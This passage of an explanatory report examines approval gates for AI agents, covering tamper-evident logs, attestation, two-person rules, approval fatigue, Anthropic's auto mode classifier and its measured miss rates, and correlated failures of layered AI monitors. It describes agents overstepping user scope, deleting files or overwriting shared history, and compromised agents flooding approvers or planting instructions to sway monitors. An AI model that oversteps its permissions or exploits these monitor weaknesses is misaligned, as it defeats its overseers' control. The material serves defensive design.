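The rule for computing digests is public, so anyone who can write to the whole log can change an entry, recompute every later one and produce a consistent false history. Signing the entries limits this to people and programs with the signing key, normally including the gateway. Deleting the most recent entries also leaves a valid chain. The log's operator can guard against both by regularly sending the latest digest to someone the log's owner cannot overrule, such as an outside auditor. If anyone then changes or deletes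 entries covered by that digest, the log no longer matches the auditor's copy.

A tamper-evident log cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded, so logs and attestation work better together. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a design in which every tool call adds a token to such a log. The token links the output to the agent's attested identity, its input and the policy decision. An auditor can then check which software wrote the entry and whether anyone changed it later.

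Apple uses a log to prevent changes as well as to reveal them. Willison (2024), in *11th June 2024*, quotes its promise that users' devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software, so a secret version gets no data. The firm could do the same for its gateway by having the key service refuse any version missing from the log. An insider could still add a weakened version to the log, but this would leave a permanent record.

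### Two people for every change

These measures protect whichever gate has been approved, so it matters who can approve one. If one engineer can weaken the gateway and add its new measurement to the key policy, the weakened gate will pass attestation. Surapani and colleagues treat the operator, who sets policy and supplies credentials, as a separate source of authority from the user. The bookkeeper may never learn that an administrator has changed what needs approval.

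The natural safeguard resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. One person proposes a change to the gate's code or policy, and a second person who understands the change must agree to it before it takes effect. The review has to cover each stage between the source code and the credential, because a change at any stage can undo the others.

| What the firm protects | Who could still rewrite it | What would make that harder |
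|---|---|---|
| Source code and approval policy | Two colluding reviewers, or an administrator who can switch off the review rule | A third person controls the review rule |
| The finished program | Whoever controls the build server | A second person rebuilds it and compares measurements |
| The accepted measurements | Whoever can edit the key policy | Two approvals and an alert for every edit |
| The log | Whoever has the signing key and controls all copies of the latest digest | A copy outside the firm |
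| The cloud account | Whoever can log in as its owner | Two people each hold part of the login |

Rebuilding the program can reveal whether the build server added something the reviewers never saw, if the same source always produces an identical file. Jin and colleagues rely on a similar check, in which users can compute the expected measurement from public code.

The two reviewers also have to be two different people. If one engineer controls both accounts, or a coding agent can use the second one, the rule doesn't ensure that two people review each change. A firm can require approval for changes to the gate itself, with each reviewer's passkey signing the digest of the new version. This reduces the number of people who can weaken the gate alone, but never to zero, because somebody owns the account that stores all the rules.

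Emergencies create pressure to bypass such rules. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out privileged access that would let staff bypass its privacy guarantees, even to resolve an outage. Industrial plants need emergency access for safety, but a late supplier payment is rarely that urgent. The firm can let payments wait until a second reviewer is awake, or have the bookkeeper pay an urgent bill directly at the bank.

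### Certificates that an action follows a rule

Some proposals from 2026 would attach mathematical evidence to the action itself. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates a written rule into an arithmetic expression that equals zero if the action satisfies the rule and is positive if it does not. "Equal" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

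Suppose the rule is that the payee's account must be A or B and the currency must be dollars. If *a* is the account in the request, *c* is its currency code and *D* is the code for dollars, the expression is:

> (*a* − A)² × (*a* − B)² + (*c* − *D*)²

A payment in dollars to account B makes both terms zero. A payment to any other account makes the first term positive, and the second term cannot cancel it because squares are never negative. The agent, or a program working for it, then produces a short cryptographic proof that the expression is zero. The certificate also identifies the rule, the action and the key for checking the proof. The receiver can check the proof without trusting the agent, repeating the computation or seeing any private data.

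The gateway can see the account and the currency, so it can check this rule directly without a certificate. Certificates are more useful when the receiver is not allowed to see the data or cannot easily repeat the work, for example when an agent must show that a payment is within a confidential credit limit. Gabbay describes the method but leaves measuring its overhead to later work.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype. Their proofs are meant to bind together the agent, the request, the circumstances and the rule, but the prototype does not yet bind the circumstances and binds the rule only partly. Over 20 runs, producing a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking it took 309, including the time to start the software. The proof was 805 bytes. Those times and that size are acceptable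 for a payment, but the prototype has had no independent audit.

They also state a limit of the whole approach. A valid proof shows that a request satisfied the rule, but the system may then execute a different request. Closing that gap requires evidence from the moment of execution, and they suggest remote attestation as one way to provide it. A gateway could close much of the gap by executing only the stored request and proving that it is running the code that does so.

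Even a perfect certificate would not be evidence that a person agreed. The agent can obtain one while the bookkeeper is asleep, because producing the proof requires only data that satisfies the rule, not a human decision. The forged invoice could come with a perfect certificate if the fraudster's account were on the supplier list. Gabbay says that a certificate proves only that the encoded rule was satisfied, not that the rule was wisely chosen.

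The rule could require a valid signature from the bookkeeper's passkey on that exact payment. The certificate would then prove that the signature exists, but the evidence that the bookkeeper agreed would still come from the passkey and the display, with all their limits. Without that requirement, a certificate can show at most that somebody once approved a rule. Relying on such a certificate may be sensible for small, routine payments. But a firm that accepts certificates in place of the bookkeeper's answer has removed the approval gate for those payments, and it should make that decision as openly as it would decide to raise a spending limit.

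## Approvers who stop reading and software that approves for them

Suppose the firm's gateway is genuine, the phone shows the right payee and amount, and only the bookkeeper can answer. If 40 payments arrive in an afternoon and the bookkeeper presses "approve" on each without reading it, the approval step won't stop any of them.

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who answer many routine requests to stop examining them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget and compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Each routine question uses up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one, so the busier guard may be less safe than it looks.

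Approval fatigue contributes to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

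Before Anthropic made auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code, it measured how well people read permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

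Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943, so a person clicking through prompts would have added very little as a backup.

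The evaluation warrants caution because Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. But knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual.

The decline during a session is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If fast clickers tended to get that command after more prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between people rather than fatigue.

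The study planted one dangerous command in each session, so it measured how often people miss such a command but not how often they would meet one in ordinary work. If one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, a developer who answered 100 prompts a day would meet one about every 100 working days. At the study's overall rate, the developer would have an 86% chance of approving it.

### What approval rates show

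One can learn little from an approval rate without also knowing how many of the requests were bad. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier figure from Anthropic. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without thinking, but a careful person would also approve nearly all the prompts because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which cannot get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

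Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. A rejection is not necessarily a safety decision, since the user chooses "No, keep planning" and explains what to change, but people who ask for changes have presumably read at least part of the plan. A plan comes once per task and describes the work in ordinary language, whereas a permission prompt may be the fiftieth of the day and contain a line of shell code.

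### Other experiments with people

No independent team was publicly known to have repeated Anthropic's study by early December 2026. Two smaller experiments suggest people can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent requests each, six of them unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file, then asked to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool were both permitted, so a reviewer could not see the problem without knowing what was in the file.

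Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

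Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from organising it around the consequence is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The better displays took about twice as long to read as the short description, which is practical for a few important requests but not for hundreds a day. The study was small, and its analyses were exploratory.

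*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Some of the seven were fairly innocent, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group approved. Others included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

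In both experiments the sessions were short, the requests were in plain language and bad requests were common, so participants had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among many routine ones. The 13.6% figure is therefore not a general limit on human attention, but the conditions in Anthropic's test were closer to how coding agents usually ask for approval.

### How auto mode decides

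Auto mode gives the decision to a separate AI model, the classifier, but many actions never reach it. The user's permission rules apply first, but auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Actions that only read or search go ahead without classifier review, as do most edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. The classifier reviews most remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

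The model checks actions in up to two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the added reasoning also let through more of the dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

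Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent's justifications, such as a statement that the user had implicitly agreed, cannot influence its decision. It also withholds the contents of files, web pages and other tool results, because these can contain prompt injections. If a web page instructs the agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but it can compare the command that would send the passwords with what the user asked for. A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

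The drawback is that the classifier cannot check where a detail came from. If an agent told to "cancel my job" picks a job number, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work.

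When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if no user is present. This limits how often an agent can try variations of a refused action and brings in a person when something has probably gone wrong. Codex also stops a session after repeated refusals.

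### How often auto mode is wrong

The 17% comes from only 52 cases. If it represents nine of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. This is a binding failure, because the agent uses a vague permission for a specific action the user never named.

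Anthropic's later results are better, though most come from different kinds of tests. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. The classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo's retest included attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

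Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The models' own resistance therefore explains nearly all of the auto mode result, which is little evidence of how well auto mode itself works.

Auto mode also did better than manual approval in Anthropic's flagged sessions. Seriously harmful actions that nobody had explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

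Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. He points out that it still missed 11% of the commands in the tester study, and asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He especially worries about harmful code that is hidden in an outside software package and run by an ordinary-looking command. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm.

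*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test from April 2026, found much worse results on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or scope was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the actions that went too far among those it did review.

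*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three coding agents on the same 128 tasks. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions (54%) that exceeded the permitted scope. Codex's checker approved 93% of such actions, and the checker in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 80%.

| Test of auto mode | Actions that should have stopped | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
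|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases of overstepping | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Anthropic, generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate*, actions the classifier reviewed | Part of 160 reviewed actions | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | 24 | 54% | 37% of 52 |

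The rates differ mainly because the tests require the classifier to make different judgments. A clearly dangerous command is fairly easy to recognise. In the ambiguous tasks, the user might ask an agent to delete old test files without saying whose files it may delete. If the agent tries to delete a colleague's files, the classifier has no instruction forbidding the deletion. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results.

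When the researchers added the missing limits to the requests, Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of the same actions, compared with 67% in a repeat run of the original requests. It also blocked 2% of permitted actions instead of 42%. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents never proposed an action outside the permitted scope. The limits came from the test's answer key, so they were complete, which a user's instructions rarely are.

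A stronger model helped less than clear limits did. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused every request in the reasoning stage. Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block, so false blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 permitted actions.

Clear limits do not help when the approver cannot tell from a command what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a clean-up command that deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, depending on a file it reads. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox and gives an AI approver a short report of the effects. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

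When harm was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with the six existing systems tested. Caper blocked 1% of the matching harmless tasks. It relies on a sandbox, which can only undo local changes, so it would not work for a bank transfer.

### Protecting the approval step or removing the person

An approval gate requires a person's agreement, so auto mode removes the gate for every action the classifier decides. Anthropic acknowledges this in its documentation.

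The case for automated approval is that people often don't review actions carefully. Many Claude Code users had already turned off approval prompts or written rules that allowed almost anything, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even with the prompts on. An automated reviewer at least examines each action it receives, however long the session. It can also save human attention for the cases that need it. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases, which left three for a person to decide, few enough to think about each one.

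The argument against automatic approval is that only the user knows what they meant. A developer who reads that an agent is about to delete a colleague's files can refuse, even though the original request never mentioned ownership. The ambiguous tests show how often a classifier fails to make that judgment. People who do read their prompts may therefore be worse off with automatic approval, and a new default applies to them too. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

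The reviewer and the agent may also share weaknesses. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model for both jobs, and Claude Code used two models from the same family. If the reviewer and the agent misunderstand a request in the same way, both fail together (a common-cause failure). Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer cannot guarantee security and does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

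For routine coding, the evidence favors an automated reviewer over prompts that nobody reads. It does not support replacing a careful person for the few actions that are serious and hard to undo, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Claude Code allows both kinds of review, because an ask rule still produces a prompt in auto mode. The bookkeeper's firm could let a classifier screen payments for obvious problems, but it should never treat the classifier's approval as the bookkeeper's.

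### Flooding the approver

A compromised agent can exploit an approver's fatigue by sending request after request until the approver accepts a bad one. Kodathala and colleagues tested their own gateway, ASU, against such floods, using a simulated approver that missed some kinds of change at assumed rates.

To limit flooding, ASU shows one pending request per session, merges identical requests and accepts at most six calls a minute from a session. A user can have no more than three pending requests across all sessions, and three refusals lock the requester out. Flooding succeeded against the simulated approver in every trial without these limits, and still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with them.

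A simple calculation shows why limits help only so much. If an approver misses a bad request with probability *p*, and each request is an independent chance, the probability of at least one miss in *k* requests is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An approver who misses one bad request in five has a 49% chance of approving at least one of three bad requests, and a 99% chance of approving at least one of 20. To keep the risk below 5% over three requests, the approver could miss no more than about one in 60. These figures assume that each decision is independent, but in practice a tired approver gets worse and a suspicious one gets better. Even so, limiting the number of requests cannot make up for an approver who often misses bad ones.

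A lockout also stops the agent's legitimate work until somebody investigates. This is acceptable for payments, and three refusals in a row are a good reason to investigate anyway.

A refusal could also cover more than one request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend letting users either reject a single action or rule out a whole approach. If the bookkeeper could refuse all payments to a given account, the agent could not keep asking to pay it slightly different amounts.

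### Fewer and better questions

Reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every action needed approval and in 62% when none did. When the gateway prompted only for amounts and new payees, they succeeded in 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the three policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so these figures don't show which is best.

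Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts do not automatically make real people read more carefully. For one group, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked those seven 53.9% of the time, no better than the people who saw every prompt.

Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When later asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. After adjustment, this group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action separately (95% interval 8 to 32 points). An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so a firm that already knows it will never pay a certain kind of bill should choose "never".

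Standing permissions further reduce the number of prompts, but each careless answer can then do more harm. In ASU's simulations, the "allow similar" option protected approvers who read the card but made those who often skipped it easier to exploit. A firm should therefore offer "allow similar" only where it has reason to think people read what they approve.

Software should be especially careful about suggesting such a permission after a series of approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of a stable preference. Any exemption for small actions also needs a running total. ASU requires a new approval once a user's actions within ten minutes reach five in number or 200 dollars in total.

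Having users approve a plan is a promising way to ask them less often, since they send many plans back. The user makes one decision with the whole task in view, and can add limits that the agent would otherwise have to guess, such as whose files it may delete. Those limits made a big difference in the tests by Yang and colleagues. But the agent writes the plan, and approving it does not bind the agent to particular actions. In Claude Code, a user who approves a plan and chooses auto mode leaves the later actions to the classifier. For the bookkeeper, a plan could settle which invoices the agent should prepare this week, while each payment to a new account would still need its own signature.

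## How layers combine and what each design stops

Neither a tired bookkeeper nor an automated reviewer is reliable enough to be the only check on a large payment. Engineers usually use defence in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines as having several protections so that a system can stay safe even if some fail. A second layer helps only in cases the first one misses, so a designer has to know how each layer fails.

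### Six designs compared

In this table, an insider is one person acting alone.

| Design | Against an insider | Against a bug | Against the agent | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware interlock | Stops remote changes, but not someone with the key | Strong if it does not depend on the faulty software | Strong if the agent has no physical access | Trips to the site and stopped work | Somebody leaves it disengaged |
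| Signed and bound approval | Stops forged and altered approvals, but not a dishonest signer | Stops changes made after approval | Stops forged, altered and reused approvals | Devices and secure enrolment | The person signs a request they misunderstood |
| Trusted display | Weak if the insider maintains the display | Shows a wrong request, but not its own errors | Exposes false descriptions | A readable card for every tool | The person does not read it |
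| Remote attestation | Reveals an altered gate | None if the bug is in the approved version | Reveals altered gate software, but not a second route | Special servers and more work per update | The approved gate is faulty or bypassed |
| Automatic reviewer | Weak if the records look right | Catches some wrong requests | Catches many clear dangers, but fewer ambiguous ones | Computing time and false refusals | It makes the same mistake as the agent |
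| Second approver | Strong unless the two collude | Helps if the bug does not affect both approvers' evidence | Helps under the same condition | Staff time and delay | Both rely on one screen or on each other |

The interlock protects well against bugs because it keeps working when the program is wrong, as it did on the Therac-20. Insiders are harder to stop this way because somebody has to hold the key, and the plant attacked with Triton was running with its key in the wrong position.

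The agent can't reach a trusted display, but a programmer who maintains the display can change what it shows. Insiders can also get past the automatic reviewer. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) points out that a correctly formed action passes every consistency check even if it should not exist at all. For example, a payment to a fake supplier passes if an employee has set up the supplier with complete paperwork.

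### The arithmetic of two layers

If two layers each miss 10% of bad requests and fail independently, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this multiplication as the reasoning behind layering, but objects that everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection each one adds.

The multiplication is wrong if one cause can defeat both layers. Reliability engineers correct for this with the beta factor, written *b* here, which is the share of a layer's failures that come from a common cause. If each layer fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is about:

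> *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

The first term covers failures from the common cause, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. With *b* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.1, the result is 0.01 + 0.0081 = 1.81%, nearly twice the simple estimate. For three layers, the second term becomes a cube.

| Common-cause share *b* | Two layers, each missing 10% | Three layers, each missing 10% | Two layers, each missing 1% |
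|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.81% | 1.07% | 0.11% |
| 0.2 | 2.64% | 2.05% | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 5.25% | 5.01% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |

With a common-cause share of 0.1, a third layer lowers the rate only from 1.81% to 1.07%, and adding more layers cannot bring it below 1%. The common cause matters more when each layer is more reliable. At the same share, two layers that each miss 1% fail together about 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

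The US nuclear regulator (NRC) explains in a risk handbook that this model is a simplification, because it treats every common cause as disabling the whole group at once. The NRC considers the model useful when data are scarce, as they are for approval gates.

Field data suggest that 0.1 is somewhat low even for ordinary equipment. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended common-cause shares from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where an earlier handbook had used 5% to 7%. Results varied widely, and some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups.

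Those figures are for groups of similar components, and layers of different kinds should have less in common. But equipment that looks different can still contain the same part. In 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, according to the NRC handbook. Similarly, two software gates from different vendors may use the same library. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) gives reviewers separate guidance on common-cause failures from hidden design defects in digital control systems.

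### When somebody looks for the shared weakness

The formula assumes that bad requests hit the shared weakness only by chance. With *b* and *p* both at 0.1, about one bad request in 100 does. An attacker who has found that weakness can send only requests that hit it, and both layers will miss every one. The 1.81% figure therefore applies to accidents and untargeted attacks, and it understates the risk from an attacker who has studied the system.

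Zanolini suggests a different approach, drawn from distributed computing theory. The designer lists the sets of checks that could fail together, then chooses an approval rule that the checks in any one set cannot satisfy on their own. For the bookkeeper's firm, one set might be every check that reads the supplier's email, and another might be every check that runs inside the gateway. The list doesn't use probabilities, so this approach works better against an attacker who chooses which checks to attack, provided the designer has not left out a set.

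### Testing independence in AI reviewers

A firm that puts two AI reviewers in a row can multiply their error rates only if their errors are independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The layers were four language models and a set of 174 text-matching rules.

| Pair | Each misses alone | Predicted if independent | Both missed |
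|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The result for the two models corresponds to a common-cause share of about 0.46. The rules were less accurate than the second model but worked much better as a second layer, because they missed different actions from the first model. Improving the rules cut the share of bad actions they missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, under a slightly stricter definition, but none of the additional actions they caught were ones that a group of three models had let through. A firm that picks its second layer by accuracy alone may choose one that misses the same actions as the first.

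No one in this test tried to evade the layers, and Yang warns against treating the result as evidence of protection against people who do. The rules had also been tuned on some of the test cases. They missed 52.9% on an outside collection covering less familiar subjects.

Adding more models to a panel helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), earlier research found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If two models must both approve an action, the pair can never miss more than the better model would alone, so adding a second model doesn't reduce safety, though it may not improve it.

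The likely explanation is that the models learned from similar material. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a coding model and a reviewer from the same family share training data and blind spots, and that the reviewer can judge the code only by the code itself unless someone supplies a separate specification. Human programmers also share blind spots to some degree. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A recent repetition with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found substantial overlap in failures.

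Human errors may still overlap less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from checking invoices, but the gap is a reason to make at least one of two reviewers a person.

#### Counting sources instead of votes

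Zanolini's test of AI monitors that approve or refuse invoice payments is the most relevant to the bookkeeper's firm. Twelve small models from four families each read one of three sources: the invoice, the company's own supplier record or the supplier's portal. A forged document could deceive the monitors that read it, whatever model they used, but not the others. Zanolini therefore counts three strong models that all read the forged invoice as one monitor.

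Planted instructions, by contrast, made many of the small models refuse correct payments. They reached monitors of every source through the note that the agent attaches to a payment. One forged document can get all four of its readers to approve, so a rule that only counts votes needs at least five approvals to be safe, and planted text can make those hard to get. A rule that requires approval from readers of two different sources can accept as few as two approvals.

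On new data, the two-source rule was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked fewer correct payments (0.9% versus 7.4%). The design still failed the worst-case test that Zanolini had set in advance, because under one attack only the readers of a single source still approved correct payments. Adding a plain program that compares the payment's fields, and that persuasive text cannot influence, fixed this for every attack measured. The approach works only for actions that somebody can check against independent records, which exist for an invoice but often not for a line of shell code.

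### A second device and a second person

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a separate phone, but their experiments could not have detected one because the attacker never controlled the computer's display, which is when the phone would help. Running more trials would not have changed the result.

The simulated approvers also read equally well on both devices, so the trials could not show whether a real person pays more attention to a phone. A useful test would falsify what the computer's screen displays, then compare how many bad payments get through with and without the phone.

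The researchers present this as a negative result, but they still consider the phone worth using if the agent's computer may be compromised or if the firm may later have to prove the approval to someone else. Even then, the phone is not a fully separate layer, because its card comes from the same gateway that executes the payment.

#### Two approvers and one screen

A small calculation shows how far a shared display limits what extra approvers can add. Suppose each approver overlooks a wrong account number 20% of the time, and the screen hides the wrong number in 1% of bad payments. If *s* is the chance of a false screen, *m* is the chance that one person overlooks a visible error and *n* is the number of approvers, a bad payment gets through with probability:

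> *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*^*n*

One approver lets through 20.8% of bad payments, two let through 5.0% and five let through 1.03%. The second approver is clearly worth having, but with more approvers, the false screen soon accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. If an attacker can falsify the screen every time, as at Bybit, *s* is 1 and adding approvers makes no difference.

The formula also assumes that the approvers decide independently. A manager who sees that the bookkeeper has already approved a payment may only glance at it, and the bookkeeper may check less carefully because the manager will look at it too. The gateway can reduce this by hiding each answer until both people have responded. Giving them different evidence helps more. For example, the manager could call the supplier instead of rereading the card.

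### Two-person approval as a general rule

Two-person approval is best suited to stopping a lone insider, as in the nuclear forces. Each person must understand the action, have the authority to refuse it, and be unable to answer for the other.

Requiring two people to approve an action makes it harder to carry out as well as harder to abuse. If each approver is available 95% of the time, both are available only about 90% of the time. Letting any two of three people approve raises this to 99.3%, but an attacker then has to deceive only two of the three. If each approver independently misses 10% of bad requests, two approvers who must both agree will approve a bad request 1% of the time. With three approvers who all answer, at least two will approve it 2.8% of the time.

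The EU's AI Act will require two-person approval for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera with a database. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so some of the uses with the most serious consequences could be exempt.

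The rule does not take effect until 2 December 2027, under a 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It covers systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The word "separately" guards somewhat against one person copying the other, but the article does not require the two to look at different evidence. *Recital 73* in the act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that one of them may be the person operating the system, that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatic log entries of the two verifications could be enough. Two officers who compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested match could easily make the same mistake, and the log would show two valid confirmations. An organisation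 that wants stronger protection could give the second person other photographs or withhold the system's confidence score.

### What the layers cost

Every layer that can stop a bad payment can also stop a good one. If four layers each wrongly refuse 2% of good payments, independently of one another, together they refuse 7.8%. In an afternoon with 40 good payments, about three suppliers would not be paid on time. Zanolini notes that requiring every layer to agree is the safest rule but also blocks the most legitimate actions.

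A selective policy can keep the number of extra prompts low. In the tests by Kodathala and colleagues, every design that bound approvals to exact actions completed all 97 harmless tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. However, the simulated approvers answered without delay, and a real bookkeeper may be unavailable.

Refusals and delays tempt people to switch a layer off. Suppose a layer misses 10% of bad requests when it is on, but staff turn it off for a quarter of the work. If bad requests are spread evenly across the work, it misses 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 32.5% of them, and more if attackers target the unprotected quarter. A milder layer that misses 20% but that everybody leaves on would stop more bad requests. Before adding a layer, a designer should ask what people will do when it blocks something urgent.

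#### Emergency overrides

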